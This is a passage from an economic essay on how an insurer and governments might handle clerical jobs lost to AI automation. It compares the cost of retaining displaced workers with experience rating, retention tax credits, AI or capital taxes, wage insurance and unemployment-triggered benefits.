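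In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI takes effect. For example, even if AI designed drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years. Two of them made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. An insurer would likewise have to connect the software to old databases, persuade regulators that its decisions were lawful, and decide who was responsible for its mistakes. If that took five years, the insurer could place all its clerks in other jobs.

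AT&T's experience supports this argument, since the company took almost sixty years to replace its operators with a technology that already existed when it started. The small share of American layoffs that employers blame on AI also supports it. But a firm can cut jobs abruptly even when adoption across the economy is slow. AT&T's engineers spent years preparing an exchange and then switched it in minutes. An insurer might similarly run its software alongside its clerks for three years, decide that it worked, and eliminate the jobs in a month.

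Preparation time helps the clerks only if the insurer uses it to move them into other jobs. Suppose it starts two years before the software is ready, moving clerks into suitable vacancies as they arise and hiring temporary staff to do the clerical work in the meantime, as AT&T did at its switchboards. When the software takes over during the third year, 374 people will still need a new position, compared with 1,400 if the insurer had started that year. If the software comes late, the insurer will have spent some money on training and temporary staff earlier than necessary. The temporary staff bear more of the risk, and the insurer would have to tell them so when it hired them.

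### Carrying workers while competitors do not

The insurer could keep the 1,400 clerks on full pay until places opened up. At the normal departure rate, 860 would still be waiting after one year and 374 after two, and all would have places before the end of the third. The insurer would pay for about 1,900 worker-years of waiting, which at 48,000 a year comes to about 91 million, or 65,000 per clerk. The 2,000 automated jobs used to cost 96 million a year in wages, so the whole wait would cost less than one year's savings.

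When many industries automate at once, waiting costs far more. If only 4 percent of staff leave each year, 1,760 clerks would be without a place after the first year, and the last of them would wait until almost the tenth year for one. The insurer would pay 355 million for about 7,400 worker-years, or about 200,000 per person.

Waiting is worthwhile, roughly, when it costs less than the clerk would lose plus what the employer saves by keeping her. In a good labor market, a dismissed clerk loses about 67,000 by the American estimates, and keeping her saves the employer up to 20,000 in severance, recruitment and training, so waiting is a reasonable use of 65,000. In a bad labor market, her loss rises to about 134,000, but waiting costs 200,000, which is much more than her loss and the employer's savings combined. It would be cheaper to pay her the whole of her expected loss and let her go.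 Individual losses vary widely, but the gap in the bad market is large enough to allow for considerable error.

Even when waiting is worthwhile overall, competition may prevent the insurer from doing it. Suppose that wages make up 60 percent of its costs and that a rival automates the same jobs and dismisses everyone at once. The insurer's costs would be roughly 8 percent above the rival's in the first full year after automation, 4 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. If the rival used its savings to cut prices, the insurer would have to match them at a loss or lose customers and the jobs that depend on them. In the common shock, the gap would start at about 11 percent and still be about 7 percent three years later.

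In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) similarly warns that a firm that adopts AI more slowly to protect jobs, and does so alone, "simply cedes the market". Anthropic sells AI software, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The insurer in the example is better off than such a firm because it gets the full benefit of the software and pays only for the staff who are waiting.

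The insurer has reasons to wait despite the competition. Its clerks know which claims are unusual and which brokers complain, and the software may turn out to need that knowledge, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia discovered. Employees who expect to lose their jobs also have little reason to show engineers how the work is done. The 8,000 employees who remain are watching how the firm treats the others, and in Moriguchi's model this is the main reason for a company to keep its promises.

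After subtracting the most it could save on severance and hiring, the insurer spends about 63 million on waiting, or 16 percent of a year's pay for the remaining 8,000 staff. It would break even if trust and better cooperation made those staff about 4 percent more productive for four years. A gain of that size is plausible in skilled work where managers can't easily monitor people, but less plausible in a call center with high turnover. Evidence from the 1930s indicates that firms with more at stake in their workers' trust kept more of their promises, but that a deep enough slump overwhelmed that difference.

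Competing firms can support displaced workers without putting any one firm at a disadvantage to the others if they all agree to the same terms, as West Coast shipping companies did with the longshoremen's union in 1960. Those companies still had to compete with trucks and railroads. An agreement among American insurers would have the same weakness if a new company could enter the market with software and no clerks.

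### Spreading the cost

Governments could make all employers contribute, or pay part of the cost themselves. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) that uncertainty about how many jobs will be lost, and how fast, is no excuse for waiting to help workers. Costs support this argument, since most employer measures are much cheaper if they begin early. Whether a policy would help depends on whether vacancies exist, who pays, and how workers prove that they qualify.

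American states already use experience rating, which bases an employer's unemployment insurance tax partly on its layoff history, and they could charge more. If the insurer had to pay the full cost of half pay for 26 weeks, dismissing a clerk would cost it an extra 12,000, and it would be worth keeping her for up to eight months instead of five while she waited for another post. Within eight months, about a quarter of the 1,400 would have found another post or left. The charge would have to be about 45,000 to make it worth keeping the average clerk until a post opened up.

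A charge that large might lead firms to hire fewer permanent staff and give more work to contractors, whom they can dismiss at no cost. It would fall on employers that had lost their customers as well as on those that had chosen to automate. Experience rating is more useful for an abrupt cut at a profitable company than for a slump.

A government could pay firms that keep workers instead of charging firms that dismiss them. Anthropic suggests tax credits over several years for companies that move staff into substantially different jobs when they adopt AI. It acknowledges that such payments can prop up unproductive firms and would be hard to enforce and protect from fraud. Much of the money could also go to firms that would have moved their staff anyway. An insurer that automated over five years with normal departures would collect the credit for all 1,181 clerks, although it could have placed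 them all without it. Restricting the credit to firms that lose jobs faster than vacancies open would waste less, much as the French economists wanted to limit short-time work subsidies to large cuts in hours.

Rules could also limit the pace of automation. Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage the speed of displacement if unemployment reached around 10 percent, provided they applied to every firm. Slowing automation may not be the cheapest way to protect workers. If the insurer had to spread its automation over five years, from the second year on it would pay for about 3,200 worker-years of work that software could do. If it automated in one year and kept the 1,400 waiting clerks, it would pay for about 1,900. The clerks would be idle for some of that time, as workers were in the car makers' Jobs Banks, but the firm could start retraining them at once. Slower automation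 does let managers find out whether the software works before they give up the people who can do the job.

A levy on all employers keeps support from depending on one firm's finances, but the fund can still fall short when every firm draws on it at once. If every employer resembled the insurer in the common shock, 1,760 of every 10,000 people would be without a place after a year. Paying each of them 60 percent of their old wage for a year would cost 13 percent of the pay of those still employed, five times the combined rate that German workers and employers now pay for unemployment insurance.

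In this example, employers would save wages worth 20 percent of the old payroll, enough to cover the benefits, which would cost a little more than half of that. But the savings would have turned into profits, lower prices and payments to software companies, which a payroll levy does not tax. Some economists and politicians therefore want to tax AI or the companies that sell it. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes a tax on the digital sector to fund a small cash benefit for everyone, which the government could raise if jobs became scarce across the economy. According to Brookings, proposals under discussion in 2026 include direct taxes on the amount of AI that companies use. Anthropic lists levies on AI use among the options it wants to study but does not yet recommend them.

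A tax on firms' AI spending would raise too little if the software is cheap. If the software costs a twentieth of the clerks' wages, the insurer spends 4.8 million a year on it and saves 91 million. The insurer's share of the benefits in the common shock would be about 51 million, more than ten times what it pays for the software. The tax would have to fall on something that grows as wages shrink, such as profits, capital gains or consumption. Anthropic also mentions taxes on capital gains and consumption.

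Third Way, another think tank, proposes temporary federal wage insurance and gives the example of a 56-year-old displaced by automation who finds work at a much lower wage. The payments work best if they start quickly and last a long time. If her annual pay fell 15 percent, from $48,000 to $40,800, a program that paid half the gap for two years would give her $7,200, about a ninth of what she would lose by age 65.

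Anthropic cites an American study suggesting that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less in unemployment benefits and pay more tax. Studies of Canadian and German programs were less encouraging. Wage insurance helps only people who find a job, so it suits a lasting shock to one occupation better than a shock that leaves few other jobs available.

Several of these plans require workers to show that AI cost them their job. A U.S. program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade had a similar rule. Workers had to apply as a group and establish that trade was the cause, and the program missed many of the people it was meant for (Equitable Growth, 2026). The think tank concludes that help has to match the size of the disruption and arrive fast. Proving that AI was the cause would be even harder. A clerk who is laid off because her employer lost customers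 to a competitor with better AI software has also lost her job to AI, but she would have no record to prove it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI. This would improve the statistics, but employers would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI.

The great advantage of ordinary unemployment insurance is that it covers workers regardless of why their jobs disappeared. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that it was not designed for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining. Marinescu proposes longer benefits for workers displaced by AI, along with retraining and wage insurance. Anthropic proposes extending benefits automatically when unemployment rises, so that workers don't have to wait for Congress.

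Anthropic's framework ties most of its stronger measures to the unemployment rate, which is easy to understand but rises late. By the time it reaches 10 percent, few workers will be quitting, and firms will have lost most of the vacancies that make redeployment cheap. The framework sensibly puts retention credits and wage insurance in its first stage, at around 5 percent unemployment, when they have the best chance of working. It also recommends watching other signs, such as wages and the share of people in the labor force.

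Unemployment statistics would also be slow to show the effect of firms protecting their staff by not hiring, because a young person who gives up looking and goes back to college does not count as unemployed. Anthropic's second stage includes monthly payments for people who have searched for a first job for some time without success, as well as for displaced workers whose benefits have run out. Young people bore most of the harm from robots in Germany, and this is one of the few proposals that would reach them, although only after months of looking for work.
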